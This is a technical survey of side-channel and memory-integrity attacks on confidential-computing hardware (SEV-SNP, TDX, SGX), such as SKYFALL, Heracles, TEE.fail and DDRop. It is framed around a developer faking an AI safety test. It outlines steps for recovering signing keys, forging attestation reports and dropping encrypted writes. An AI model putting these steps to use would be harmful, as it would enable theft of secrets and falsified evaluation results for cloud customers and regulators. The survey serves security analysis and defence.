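The hypervisor detects an access by reading the guest's physical address with the wrong encryption key. The read returns only zeros, but the time it takes shows whether the guest has used that cache line. With one recording per prompt, the attack reconstructed prompts with an average similarity score of 91.5% for the model Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3.

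The experiments ran on three generations of Xeon processors, with fixed clock speeds and guests that had a single virtual processor. A busy server would probably produce noisier recordings, but the developer in the safety-test example controls the server and can keep its load low.

Hornetz and colleagues also used oblivious RAM to build a tokenizer whose memory accesses do not depend on the text, and found the loss of speed acceptable. Oblivious RAM is too slow for many other programs. As a more general remedy, they propose that processors label each cache line with the identity of its encryption key, so that the hypervisor's reads no longer interfere with the guest's data.

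Fixing the tokenizer protects only one stage. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) reconstructs the outputs of locally run models from cache traces, and *SparSEEty* (2026) extracts tokens from systems that save time by skipping parts of a model's calculations. What these systems skip depends on the text, so a constant-time version would have to do all the calculations they were designed to avoid. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network, have the same problem.

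### SKYFALL

A team from ETH Zurich and Google made the SKYFALL attack public in November 2026. It exploits the way AMD processors search the L1 data cache. Constant-time code does not protect against it because the attack reads the data itself.

The cache consists of sets, and each set has several slots called ways. An address determines the set but not the way. Checking every way on each read would take too much time, so the processor predicts the right one using a small hash of the address called a micro-tag, or µtag. It chooses the way whose µtag matches, then checks the full physical address. Because the hash is small, two different addresses can have the same µtag.

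If the full check fails, the processor repeats the read. By then it may already have passed the wrong data to later instructions. That data can affect how long other instructions take, so an attacker who measures their timing can work out the data. This flaw is one of the Transient Scheduler Attacks (TSA), a group that AMD disclosed on July 8, 2025.

Earlier TSA attacks used µtags that the processor computed from virtual addresses. *SKYFALL* showed that the processor also computes µtags from physical addresses when it performs certain privileged operations or uses its own internal memory. An attacker can therefore look for a virtual address whose µtag matches that of a physical address the attacker is not allowed to read.

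To attack a confidential VM, the hypervisor deliberately tries to start it in a way that makes the processor abort. Before aborting, the processor loads part of the VM's saved state into the cache, and it does not perform the usual cleanup. The hypervisor then reads from its own matching address. The way predictor selects the slot that still holds the guest's data, and the timing reveals the contents.

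*New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the team used this method to read a guest's saved registers. In one test, the team recovered the key to the guest's encrypted disk by modifying the guest's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. A real attacker could not do this unnoticed, because modifying the kernel changes the measurement. The team says a hypervisor could use SEV-Step to advance an unmodified guest to the same point. That seems plausible because SEV-Step already works on SEV-SNP, but the key recovery in the test did not depend on it.

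SKYFALL can also read some of a VM's memory. Outside confidential VMs, it has recovered decrypted microcode patches and data from System Management Mode, a protected mode reserved for firmware.

AMD assigned the flaw CVE-2026-40671 and lists a microcode fix dated August 12, 2026. It planned to send platform firmware for the fix to server makers in November and to fix embedded chips later. Server owners have to get the BIOS update from the manufacturer. If manufacturers are as slow as they were with the SGX flaws, many EPYC servers will stay exposed into January 2027.

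Newer processors also need patches. AMD has corrected its earlier statement that its Zen 5 processors were not vulnerable to two of the original TSA flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). AMD also disclosed a new TSA flaw, CVE-2026-0004, that may expose data in the L1 cache. Google has protected its Zen 5 servers against these attacks between VMs and between a VM and its host. To protect programs within the same VM, customers must install a patched kernel and then stop and restart the VM. On a confidential VM, the new kernel also changes the measurement, so verifiers need a new expected value.

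### Which leaks can falsify a result

None of these attacks has produced a forged attestation report. AMD's signing key stays in the Secure Processor, which is separate from the cores that the attacks target. The key that signs TDX quotes is more exposed because it belongs to an SGX enclave that shares hardware with the hypervisor. However, TDXRay, TDXdown and TDXploit took secrets from guests, not from that enclave. Chuang and colleagues stole a key that certifies TDX quotes, but they needed physical access to the machine. By contrast, *Mior* (2026), which became public in the same week as SKYFALL, can forge SEV-SNP reports. CacheWarp can alter a guest's calculations by discarding its recent writes to memory.

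A leaked secret can still help a developer publish a false safety result. If the testing program signs its scores with its own private key, a developer who obtains that key can sign false scores. Constant-time code would protect the key from single-stepping, but on an unpatched machine the developer could use SKYFALL to read it from the registers.

The developer could also use a stolen disk-encryption key to decrypt the VM's disk, change the model's weights or the list of correct answers, and encrypt the disk again. The SEV-SNP measurement would not normally reveal the change, so the measured software would have to check the files itself.

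The developer could also cheat without changing anything in the VM. Suppose an outside body supplies secret test questions, encrypted so that only the confidential VM can read them. The developer records the tokenizer's memory accesses during the first test, reconstructs most of the questions, and trains its next model on them. That model's score on the same test will be misleading, even though the program runs correctly and the processor signs an accurate report. The outside body can limit the damage by requiring the developer to commit to a hash of the weights before each test and by never reusing questions.

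## Reading secrets from encrypted memory

Constant-time code hides which addresses a program uses, but the program still writes its data to memory. A TEE encrypts that data, but servers encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Anyone who can see the ciphertext can tell when a value repeats, and sometimes that is enough to work out a program's secret keys, including the keys behind Intel's attestation. The attacks below all rely on this, and none of them recovers the memory encryption key.

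On most AMD servers, a hostile hypervisor can read the ciphertext with ordinary software. On Intel servers, and on AMD servers with a newer protection, the attacker needs a device on the memory bus, the wiring between the processor and the memory modules.

### How servers encrypt memory

Servers encrypt memory with AES, a cipher that works on blocks of 16 bytes. The memory controller combines each block with a number called the tweak, which it calculates from the block's physical address. It encrypts the result and then combines it with the tweak again:

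C = E(P xor T) xor T

P is the original data, T the tweak, E encryption with the guest's AES key, and C the ciphertext that goes to memory. Xor compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. Cryptographers call this arrangement XEX, and AES-XTS is its standardised form. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD uses AES-128-XEX on its Milan processors and AES-256-XTS from the next generation, Genoa, onwards. Intel uses AES-XTS for TDX and for SGX on servers. Key length makes no difference to these attacks.

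For example, suppose blocks were 4 bits long instead of 128, and the cipher encrypted 0101 as 1100, 0100 as 0111 and 1010 as 0010.

| Write | T | P | P xor T | E(P xor T) | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First write to address A | 0110 | 0011 | 0101 | 1100 | 1010 |
| Later write of the same data to A | 0110 | 0011 | 0101 | 1100 | 1010 |
| Write of different data to A | 0110 | 0010 | 0100 | 0111 | 0001 |
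| Write of the first data to address B | 1001 | 0011 | 1010 | 0010 | 1011 |

An attacker who sees the ciphertext 1010 twice at address A can tell that the second write changed nothing, even without knowing that the data are 0011. The tweak makes the same data encrypt differently at address B, which prevents an attacker from finding identical data by searching the whole memory for matching blocks. However, the tweak does not depend on time, and on SEV-SNP it stays the same for as long as the virtual machine exists.

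Mixing in a fresh value at every write would solve the problem, and the first version of SGX, for desktops and laptops, did this. *Obelix* (2025) explains that this version could store the values because it protected only a small amount of memory, and that the method does not scale to virtual machines with many gigabytes of memory. Intel's change to deterministic encryption raised the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB, according to Chuang and colleagues. The change also gave up freshness, the guarantee that memory returns the latest value written. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel has discontinued the older design, partly for performance reasons, and that a fix for current servers would need new hardware in the processor.

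### What repeated ciphertext reveals

Many cryptographic programs use a conditional swap, which exchanges two values if a secret bit is 1 and leaves them alone if it is 0. A constant-time version writes both values back to memory either way, so its timing and the addresses it accesses stay the same. But the ciphertext changes only if the program swaps the values. *Cipherfix* (2022) points out that an attacker who compares the ciphertext before and after the swap learns the secret bit. Researchers call this a collision attack.

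A dictionary attack recovers the values themselves. *CipherGuard* (2025) gives the example of a function that checks whether a particular bit of a secret number is set and returns 1 or 0. If the program stores the answer at the same address each time, and nothing else in the block changes, only two ciphertexts appear there. Once the attacker knows which one means 1, the sequence of ciphertexts reveals the secret number. A dictionary works for only one address, because the tweak differs at every other address.

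*Obelix* describes constant-time code as particularly vulnerable to these attacks. Programmers also have to mix a random value into sensitive data before every write, so that repeated data no longer produce repeated ciphertext. This slows the program down, and they have to find every place that needs it. In *CipherH*, Deng, Li and colleagues found more than 200 vulnerable points in the RSA and elliptic-curve code of the widely used libraries OpenSSL, MbedTLS and WolfSSL.

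### CipherLeaks and the hypervisor's view

SGX and TDX prevent software outside the TEE from reading or writing its ciphertext, while the first release of SEV-SNP prevented only writing (Wilke's thesis makes this comparison). A hypervisor could therefore watch an SEV-SNP guest's encrypted memory change as the guest ran.

CipherLeaks, published in 2021, was the first attack to exploit this. Whenever the hypervisor interrupts a guest, the processor saves the guest's registers to the same memory address. The attacker interrupts the guest repeatedly, builds a dictionary of register values and their ciphertexts, and uses it to follow a cryptographic calculation. The attack broke the constant-time RSA and ECDSA code in OpenSSL. AMD responded by mixing a random value into the registers before each save.

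That fix protected only the saved registers. Li, Wilke and colleagues showed in *A Systematic Look at Ciphertext Side Channels on AMD SEV-SNP* that the same leak exists in any page of guest memory, including the stacks and heaps where programs keep their working data. For example, the guest's operating system copies a program's registers onto a stack when it switches to another program. The attacks in CipherLeaks and this follow-up took between half a second and nine seconds to recover keys.

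### Heracles and guessed data

These attacks reveal only values that repeat, and a password that passes through memory once gives the attacker nothing to compare. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025), in *Heracles*, found a way to read such values on SEV-SNP. The hypervisor is allowed to ask AMD's Secure Processor to move a guest's pages to other physical addresses, and the memory controller re-encrypts each page with the tweak for its new address. The attack uses this to test guesses:

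1. The hypervisor records the ciphertext of the page that holds the secret.
2. It sends the guest a network packet filled with a guess. The guest's kernel copies the packet into its own memory, where the processor encrypts it with the guest's key.
3. The hypervisor has the secret page moved away and the page with the guess moved to the old address.
4. If the new ciphertext matches the recorded one, the guess was right. If not, the hypervisor tries another.

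Guessing a whole 16-byte block would take about 2^127 attempts on average, which is infeasible. The researchers instead interrupted the guest while it copied a secret one byte at a time into an empty buffer. At each step they already knew the other 15 bytes of the block, so they needed at most 256 guesses per byte, or 4,096 for a 16-byte key.

AMD's processors normally copy memory in larger pieces, up to 96 bytes at once. Schlüter and colleagues found that the hypervisor can force byte-by-byte copying by marking the memory as uncacheable. They then single-stepped the copy with SEV-Step. Recovering each random byte took 1.3 seconds on average, or about 21 seconds for a 16-byte key. They also recovered passwords typed into the Linux programs Bash and sudo, session cookies from a web server, and a secret exponent from MbedTLS. A 16-character password took about 6.5 seconds.

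The team ran its attacks on a Zen 3 processor and confirmed only that the page-moving function was present on two newer models. In May 2025 AMD published a firmware specification that lets operators restrict page moves. Restricting them stops this attack, but cloud providers lose some flexibility because they move pages to reorganize memory and fit more customers on a machine.

### HyperTheft and model weights

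A cloud provider might want to steal the weights of a customer's model. The intermediate results that a neural network writes to memory depend on its weights, so the weights affect which ciphertexts repeat. In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this pattern of repeated ciphertexts to build a working substitute for a model running inside a TEE. Neural networks had looked safe from most side channels because they perform the same sequence of matrix calculations whatever their weights are.

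The pattern contains too little information to recover each weight, and a few wrong weights among millions can ruin a model. The attack therefore uses a second neural network, which takes a recording of repeated ciphertexts and produces a complete set of weights that would do the same job as the victim's. The attacker trains this network in advance on their own models. To do so, they need to know the type of input the victim accepts, such as chest X-rays, and whether it predicts a category or a quantity. They do not need to know the victim's structure or send it any queries.

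A yes-or-no model requires one recording, and a model that chooses among several categories requires one per category. The team generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, with test accuracies of 77% to 97%. The stolen weights also helped attackers tell whether a particular record had been in the victim's training data.

These results matter for a hospital's diagnostic model, since a substitute that is right most of the time may be worth stealing. They are much less of a threat to a large language model, which selects each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more, because the same method would need a separate substitute for every token. Large models also normally keep their weights and intermediate results in GPU memory, not the memory these attacks observe.

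### Ciphertext hiding

AMD introduced ciphertext hiding with its Zen 5 processors. The hardware checks the hypervisor's reads of guest memory as well as its writes. Schlüter and colleagues expect this to stop Heracles and all other software attacks that depend on ciphertext. The feature is off by default, and most installed servers lack the hardware for it. The team could not switch it on even with a processor that reported support for it, so they could not measure how much it slows a machine down.

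The guest can be set to start only with ciphertext hiding on, and the attestation report records whether it is on. In the safety-test example, the regulator could reject any report from an AMD server without ciphertext hiding enabled. This check would be worth doing, but it would protect only against software attacks. Schlüter and colleagues warned that an attacker who could read the memory bus might still be able to use ciphertext attacks against SEV-SNP with ciphertext hiding, and against TDX.

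### Membuster

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, had already read the memory bus of a computer running SGX. Their attack, Membuster, recorded only addresses, which SGX does not encrypt. The data revealed nothing, because SGX at that time still used a fresh value to encrypt each write.

The addresses were enough to reveal sensitive data from the spelling checker Hunspell and the data store Memcached after a single run of each program, because the locations these programs read depend on the words or records they look up. Most of a program's accesses are invisible from outside the processor, because a memory request appears on the bus only when the data are in none of the processor's caches. Membuster had to overcome this difficulty, which attacks inside the processor do not have.

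Chuang and colleagues cite a cost of about $170,000 for this kind of set-up. They say operators of services that depend on TEEs often argued that physical attacks required expensive equipment and controlled laboratory conditions.

### WireTap and TEE.fail

Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University undermined that argument in autumn 2025 with two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that read ciphertext from the bus. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, dates WireTap's disclosure to September 30 and TEE.fail's to October 28.

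| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Generation of memory | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Processors | third-generation Intel Xeon Scalable | fifth-generation Intel Xeon Scalable, AMD Zen 5 EPYC |
| TEEs attacked | SGX | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| Cost of equipment | under $1,000 | under $1,000 |
| Intel key obtained | attestation key | Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) |

Both attacks use an interposer, a small circuit that sits between the processor and a memory module. It is passive, meaning it copies the signals to a recording instrument without changing them. Using second-hand parts and outdated instruments reduced the cost.

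Old instruments cannot keep up with a modern memory bus at full speed. According to Keysight, WireTap slowed the bus to 1,333 million transfers per second so that its instrument could record every transfer.

The team next had to get the right data onto the wires they were monitoring. Intel requires at least eight memory modules before it will enable SGX or TDX, which on DDR5 means sixteen channels, and the TEE.fail equipment could observe only one. The team worked out how the processor assigns addresses to modules and changed the operating system to place the enclave's important pages on the observed channel. They also flushed the caches to force the enclave's data out to memory. They used a controlled-channel attack, the page-fault technique from 2015, to stop the enclave at chosen points and start recording at the right moment.

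The attacker can now see the enclave's ciphertext while the enclave creates a signature with ECDSA, a widely used signature method. For each signature, the enclave picks a secret random number k, which it uses only once, and multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by k. To save time, the code first prepares a table of small multiples of the point, then works through k a few bits at a time and fetches the table entry for each group of bits.

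The table's contents are not secret, so the attacker can build a dictionary of their ciphertexts. Whenever the enclave fetches an entry, the attacker looks up its ciphertext in the dictionary and learns the corresponding bits of k. For example, if the code processed k four bits at a time, the table would have 16 entries, and 64 fetches would reveal all of a 256-bit k. Chuang and colleagues obtained Intel's key by observing only one signing operation.

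### From the one-time number to the private key

An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The signer calculates r from k, and then calculates s from the private key d and the hash h of the message:

s = (h + r·d)/k mod n

The number n is a fixed, public property of the curve, and "mod n" means keeping only the remainder after division by n. Anyone with the message and its signature knows h, r and s. The two unknowns, k and d, protect each other, since a single equation cannot determine both. An attacker who learns k can rearrange the equation to find d:

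d = (s·k − h)/r mod n

For example, an attacker might learn from the bus that a toy signature with n = 23, r = 5, h = 10 and s = 17 used k = 4.

- s·k = 17 × 4 = 68.
- 68 − 10 = 58, which leaves a remainder of 12 after division by 23.
- Dividing by 5 is the same as multiplying by 14 here, because 5 × 14 = 70 leaves a remainder of 1.
- 12 × 14 = 168, which leaves a remainder of 7.

The private key is therefore d = 7. Signing the same message with this key gives the original signature. The sum h + r·d is 10 + 35 = 45, which leaves 22 modulo n. Dividing 22 by 4, which modulo n means multiplying by 6, gives 132, which leaves 17, the value of s. On a real curve n has dozens of digits, but a computer can do the same calculation almost instantly.

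The attacker may not need all of k. Trail of Bits' *ECDSA* (2020) describes LadderLeak, an attack that recovers the private key from a leak of less than one bit of k per signature. Such attacks combine information from many signatures, so a recording with gaps could still be useful.

### The keys and the services

WireTap obtained an SGX attestation key in less than 45 minutes. The team could then forge quotes that Intel's verification library accepted. They demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks. They used a forged attestation to join the test version of SECRET, the privacy network that had already lost its master secret to ÆPIC Leak, and received the secret that all the nodes share.

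In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues obtained the PCK, one step higher in Intel's attestation chain, which let them forge quotes for TDX as well as SGX. Intel says the method extends to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6.

On an AMD Zen 5 EPYC server with ciphertext hiding enabled, the team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time ECDSA code inside a confidential VM. Ciphertext hiding did not prevent this because it controls what the hypervisor can read, and the interposer bypasses the hypervisor. The keys belonged to software in the guest, not to AMD, so the team could not use them to forge AMD attestation reports. AMD confirms the attack in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no mitigation.

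Chuang and colleagues also attacked software already in use. BuilderNet, part of Ethereum's infrastructure, handles millions of dollars each month and uses TDX to prevent the operators who assemble blocks of transactions from seeing or exploiting them. The team showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. They also broke the guarantees of dstack, Phala's toolkit for running ordinary applications under TDX, and ran a language-model service outside any TEE while it passed Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation checks.

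The attack on SECRET used the interposer to read a private key directly from the network's own enclave, then used that key to obtain the master key. Neither step involved forged attestation, so even if Intel rewrote its attestation enclaves to resist ciphertext attacks, every other program that handles secrets in a server TEE would still need the same protection.

### What the attacker needs

CipherLeaks and Heracles require only control of the hypervisor, so a cloud provider, or a hacker who had taken over its host software, could carry them out remotely. WireTap and TEE.fail also require someone to open the server and fit an interposer between a memory module and its slot. A technician with a few minutes alone in a data centre would have physical access but lack control over the operating system, while a hacker with administrator rights would lack the physical access.

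The developer in the safety-test example has both, and as much time as it wants. Once it had the key from one Intel machine, it could remove the interposer, and the regulator couldn't tell from the machine's patch status or quotes that one had been there.

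## Replaying and dropping writes to encrypted memory

WireTap and TEE.fail only read the memory bus. An attacker who can also control what the memory stores can make a confidential VM work with old data, or make a processor sign a measurement of software that never ran. The attacker does this without decrypting anything, either by putting an old ciphertext back (a replay) or by stopping a new one from reaching the memory.

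### Integrity and freshness

Memory has integrity if a TEE reads from each address only data that it wrote there itself. Freshness also requires the data to be the latest written there.

Encryption alone does not let the processor detect data that has been altered or replaced with an older copy. If an attacker changes a ciphertext at random, it decrypts to noise, but the processor cannot detect this and keeps computing with the result. The usual remedy is a message authentication code (MAC), a short check value that the processor calculates from the data, the address and a secret key. An attacker without the key cannot produce a matching MAC for altered data. However, an old ciphertext and its old MAC still pass the check if restored together, because the processor made both.

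The 4-bit toy cipher from the previous section shows how this could affect a test score. Suppose a safety-test program stores its count of a model's dangerous answers at address A, where the tweak is 0110. The count is 2 when the model gives another dangerous answer.

| Step | Count | Ciphertext at address A |
|---|---|---|
| The program writes 2 | 0010 | 0001 |
| The program writes 3, but the attacker drops the write | 0011 | still 0001 (it should be 1010) |
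| The program reads the count | 0010 | 0001 |

To read the count, the processor combines 0001 with the tweak and gets 0111. It decrypts this to 0100 and combines the result with the tweak again, which gives 0010, or 2. The decryption is correct, but the count leaves out the third dangerous answer. If the attacker drops every later update too, the count stays at 2 for the rest of the test.

### The counter tree in early SGX

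The first version of SGX, on desktops and laptops, could detect stale data because it kept track of how often each piece of memory had changed:

1. The processor gives each 64-byte line of enclave memory a counter and increases it at every write.
2. It uses the counter in both the encryption and the MAC, so an old ciphertext does not match the current counter.
3. There are too many counters to keep on the chip, so the processor stores them in ordinary memory, where an attacker could roll them back together with the data. To prevent this, it gives each group of eight counters a MAC and a counter of its own, one level up.
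4. It repeats this until the top level is small enough to stay inside the chip, out of the attacker's reach.

When the processor reads a line, it checks the MACs up this tree until it reaches a counter it already holds. If a check fails, it stops using the protected memory until someone restarts the machine. In the example, the counter for address A would have increased when the program wrote 3. The old ciphertext corresponds to the previous counter value, so the processor would have rejected it.

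The integrity tree needs about 16 bytes of counters and MACs for every 64 bytes of data, or roughly 250 GB for 1 TB of protected memory. Each level has one eighth as many counters as the level below, so when Intel raised the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB, keeping the tree would have added about four levels. Whenever the counters are not in the cache, the processor has to fetch them from memory before it can verify the data. Intel and AMD left the tree out on servers to avoid this overhead.

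### What servers check instead

Intel TDX has two integrity modes. In the default mode, logical integrity, each 64-byte line of memory has an extra bit that shows whether the line belongs to a confidential VM. If the hypervisor writes to the line, the bit changes, and the guest gets an error when it next reads the line.

The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds a 28-bit MAC to each line, so a random alteration has about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing the integrity check. Intel offers this mode on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. The MAC does not include a counter, so an old line replayed with its old MAC still passes the check.

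For integrity, AMD's SEV-SNP relies on the Reverse Map Table, which, as *Mior* describes it, records who owns each physical page and what they may do with it. The processor uses the table to block the hypervisor's writes to a guest's pages, but it does not check the data that come back from memory. (Researchers have also attacked the way the Secure Processor sets up the table.)

| Protection | Hypervisor writes to guest memory | Someone alters data on the bus | Someone restores old data on the bus |
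|---|---|---|---|
| Counter tree | detected | detected | detected |
| TDX logical integrity | detected | missed | missed |
| TDX cryptographic integrity | detected | detected | missed |
| SEV-SNP page-ownership table | blocked | missed | missed |

Four attacks have exploited the lack of freshness, each in a different way:

| | CacheWarp | BadRAM | Battering RAM | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | November 2023 | December 2024 | autumn 2025 | September 2026 |
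| Method | discards new data in the processor's cache | makes a module report a false size | redirects addresses on the bus | makes a module discard writes |
| Physical access | none | usually once | once | once |
| Equipment cost | none | under $10 | about $50 | $159 in parts |
| TEEs affected | SEV-ES, SEV-SNP | SEV-SNP | server SGX, SEV-SNP | TDX, server SGX, SEV-SNP |

### CacheWarp

A processor normally writes new data to its cache first and copies it to memory later. Until then, memory holds the old value. The invd instruction empties the cache without copying anything back, and a hypervisor has the privileges to run it.

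*CacheWarp* used the INVD instruction against guests protected by SEV-SNP and its predecessor, SEV-ES. The hypervisor interrupts the guest just after the write to be undone. It ensures that the guest's other recent changes have reached memory, then discards those still in the cache. When the guest resumes, it reads the old value. AMD had claimed that SEV-SNP prevents all attacks on integrity, but the page-ownership table could not stop this one because the hypervisor never wrote to the guest's memory.

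The attacker's gain depends on the old value. When a program calls a function, it stores the address the function should return to. If the hypervisor undoes that write, the function returns to an address left by an earlier call, and the program skips or repeats part of its work. Elsewhere in memory, the old value is often zero. On Linux, user number 0 is the administrator, so if the hypervisor undoes the write that stores an ordinary user's number, the program may treat that user as the administrator.

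*CacheWarp* used such tricks to log into an OpenSSH server without authenticating and to gain administrator rights through the sudo program. It also recovered a complete RSA private key from Intel's IPP cryptographic library.

One wrong RSA signature can be enough to reveal the key. To save time, programs usually calculate a signature separately modulo two secret primes, p and q, and then combine the halves. Suppose a stale value spoils only the half for p. The faulty signature s' is then still correct modulo q. Anyone who knows the message m and the public numbers e and N = p·q can calculate

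q = gcd(s'^e − m, N)

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. For example, take p = 5, q = 11, N = 55, e = 3 and m = 2. The correct signature is 18, because 18³ = 5,832, which leaves 2 after division by 55. A fault in the half for p might give 29 instead. Then 29³ − 2 = 24,387, which is divisible by 11 but not by 5, so its greatest common divisor with 55 is 11. The attacker now has q, divides N by it to get p, and can work out the private key.

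For a developer who wants to change a score, a dropped write is more useful than a voltage fault because it leaves the program with a plausible old number instead of a random one. Single-stepping also lets the hypervisor choose when to drop the write. CacheWarp demonstrated attacks on keys and logins, but nothing in the method limits it to those targets.

AMD fixed the problem on its Zen 3 server processors with a microcode update and said that Zen 4 was not affected. It did not fix earlier generations, which lack SEV-SNP.

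Researchers have since found other software attacks that make SEV-SNP use stale data. According to AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, a malicious hypervisor can change a setting so that the Secure Processor ignores the CPU's caches. When the Secure Processor then copies a guest's page, it may copy old data from memory and lose the guest's latest changes. In February, AMD (2026) listed another flaw, CVE-2025-0029, which could let a host selectively drop a guest's direct memory access (DMA) writes, which devices use to put data straight into memory.

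### BadRAM

When a server starts, its firmware reads the size of each memory module from a small chip on the module. BadRAM changes the size stored on that chip to twice the real size.

If a 16 GB module reports a capacity of 32 GB, the processor uses addresses with one more bit than the module can handle, and the module ignores the extra bit. The addresses at 3 GB and 19 GB, for example, then reach the same memory cell and are called aliases. If the page-ownership table assigns the page at 3 GB to a guest and the one at 19 GB to the hypervisor, the processor enforces both entries, but the hypervisor can still read and overwrite the guest's ciphertext through its own page.

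SEV-SNP had stopped the hypervisor from writing to encrypted guest memory, but Wilke, one of the researchers, explains that aliasing restored that ability. The team used it to forge attestation reports. While a confidential VM starts, the Secure Processor keeps the VM's measurement encrypted in ordinary memory. An attacker can start an approved VM, record the ciphertext of its measurement, then start a different VM and replace its measurement's ciphertext with the recorded one. The Secure Processor then decrypts and signs the approved VM's measurement.

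ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* reports that the equipment cost less than $10 and that the attack could also insert backdoors into any SEV-protected VM. AMD rated the flaw medium severity. Changing the chip normally requires physical access to the module, but some manufacturers leave the chip unlocked, which lets software with enough privileges rewrite it.

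The attack is simple to prevent because the aliases exist from the moment the machine starts. The firmware can write to one address and check whether the data also appear at another. According to Wilke, SGX and TDX already ran such a check at boot. AMD added one in a firmware update, and SEV-SNP attestation reports can now show that the machine completed it.

### Battering RAM

A check at start-up cannot find aliases that appear later. The Battering RAM interposer passes all signals through unchanged while the machine starts and checks its memory. The attacker then flips a switch, and the interposer silently redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). The attestation report still accurately records that the machine found no aliases at start-up.

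On Intel servers, the attack exposes enclave contents because all SGX enclaves on a server share one memory encryption key. According to Keysight, the researchers captured ciphertext from a victim's enclave and replayed it into their own new enclave, which could then read the data. The new enclave must use the same physical address for the tweak to match, but the hostile operating system decides where each enclave goes. An attacker who can read any enclave could in principle also read the Intel enclaves that hold the attestation key and the PCK.

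On AMD servers, each confidential VM has its own key, so the same technique would produce only noise. The researchers instead replayed the encrypted measurement of a legitimate VM while a malicious one was starting, as BadRAM had done. The Secure Processor then attested a VM containing a backdoor as legitimate.

Battering RAM affects SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory. Intel describes the attack as specific to third-generation Xeon platforms. It does not work on TDX. According to *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD plans no mitigation for aliasing attacks by someone with physical access to the motherboard, because such attacks fall outside SEV-SNP's threat model.

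### DDRop

Newer servers use DDR5 memory, whose redesigned command format makes Battering RAM's redirection impractical. As a result, for about a year there was no published active attack on TDX from the memory bus. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) found in *DDRop* that an attacker does not need redirection and can drop writes instead.

*SecDDR* (2022), a proposal for low-cost secure memory, already described an attacker who manipulates the command and address signals so that a write never reaches its destination. A later read then returns the old data with a matching MAC.

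DDR5 modules check incoming commands for transmission errors. If a command fails the check, the module discards it and alerts the processor, which can send it again. The DDRop interposer causes such an error in a write command and suppresses the alert, so the module discards the write and the processor continues as if it had succeeded.

Unlike the TEE.fail equipment, the DDRop interposer runs at DDR5's full speed, which makes it harder to notice. The parts cost De Meulemeester and colleagues $159 per system when they built ten at a time, excluding development and assembly. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5, and the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading data from it.

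Battering RAM can redirect addresses, which lets an attacker restore any ciphertext recorded earlier. DDRop is less flexible in this respect because it can only drop writes, leaving the attacker with whatever the memory already contains. The attacker therefore has to put something useful there first.

### From one dropped write to any address

The page tables that the TDX module manages for each guest, which Intel calls Secure Extended Page Tables, are in ordinary memory, encrypted with the guest's key. The attack on them works in outline as follows:

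1. The attacker starts a confidential VM of their own and prepares a page of memory whose ciphertext decrypts, under that VM's key, to page-table entries of the attacker's choice. The VM can create this ciphertext by writing the entries as if they were ordinary data.
2. The hypervisor asks the TDX module to add a new page table for the VM and supplies the prepared page.
3. The TDX module writes empty entries to the page to clear it. The interposer drops these writes.
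4. The prepared ciphertext is still there. The processor decrypts it and accepts the result as the VM's page table.
5. The attacker's VM can now map its own memory onto any physical address in the machine.

De Meulemeester and colleagues report that the attack works every time. It uses requests that every hypervisor needs to manage a guest's memory and does not depend on a bug in the victim's software. Cryptographic integrity does not stop it, because the prepared ciphertext and its MAC were both generated with the VM's own key.

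Each confidential VM has its own key, so an attacker's VM that can reach a victim's page reads only noise, and the victim reads noise if the attacker writes to the page. In logical integrity mode, the processor does not detect the write, because the extra bit shows only that a confidential VM owns the line, and the attacker's VM is also confidential. In cryptographic integrity mode, the MAC would be wrong for the victim's key, and the processor would detect the change.

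### Switching on a victim's debug mode

TDX has a debug mode that lets the hypervisor read and write a guest's memory so that developers can find faults in their software. Verifiers check that this mode is off. It is controlled by a flag in the guest's control structure, which the TDX module keeps in encrypted memory.

The attacker's VM overwrites the part of the victim's control structure that contains this flag. The attacker doesn't have the victim's key, so they can't choose what the new ciphertext will decrypt to. But the result is effectively random and the flag is a single bit, so each attempt has a 50% chance of switching debug mode on. The chance that five attempts all fail is about 3%.

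Once the flag is set, the hypervisor requests the victim's memory from the TDX module and receives it in plaintext. The attacker then restores the control structure's original ciphertext, which doesn't require the victim's key. When the attacker's VM reads the original line under its own key, it gets noise. When it later writes that noise back to the same address, the processor encrypts it to the original ciphertext. The victim continues to run, and its attestation reports show nothing unusual.

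De Meulemeester and colleagues demonstrated this only in logical integrity mode. That mode is still the default, so cloud customers have to find out which one their provider uses.

The debug interface also allows writing, so the developer in the safety-test example could in principle change the score before the program puts it in the attestation report.

### Overwriting a launch measurement

The other case study needs no victim, because the attacker starts their own confidential VM with any software they like. The VM's control structure also holds its launch measurement, which Intel calls MRTD. Because the processor encrypts this control structure with the key of the attacker's own VM, the VM can write to it in plaintext and replace the measurement with that of a legitimate VM.

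The VM then requests an attestation report in the normal way. The TDX module reads the measurement from memory and returns a valid report for software that the VM is not running. Intel's Quoting Enclave signs the report because it passes the enclave's checks.

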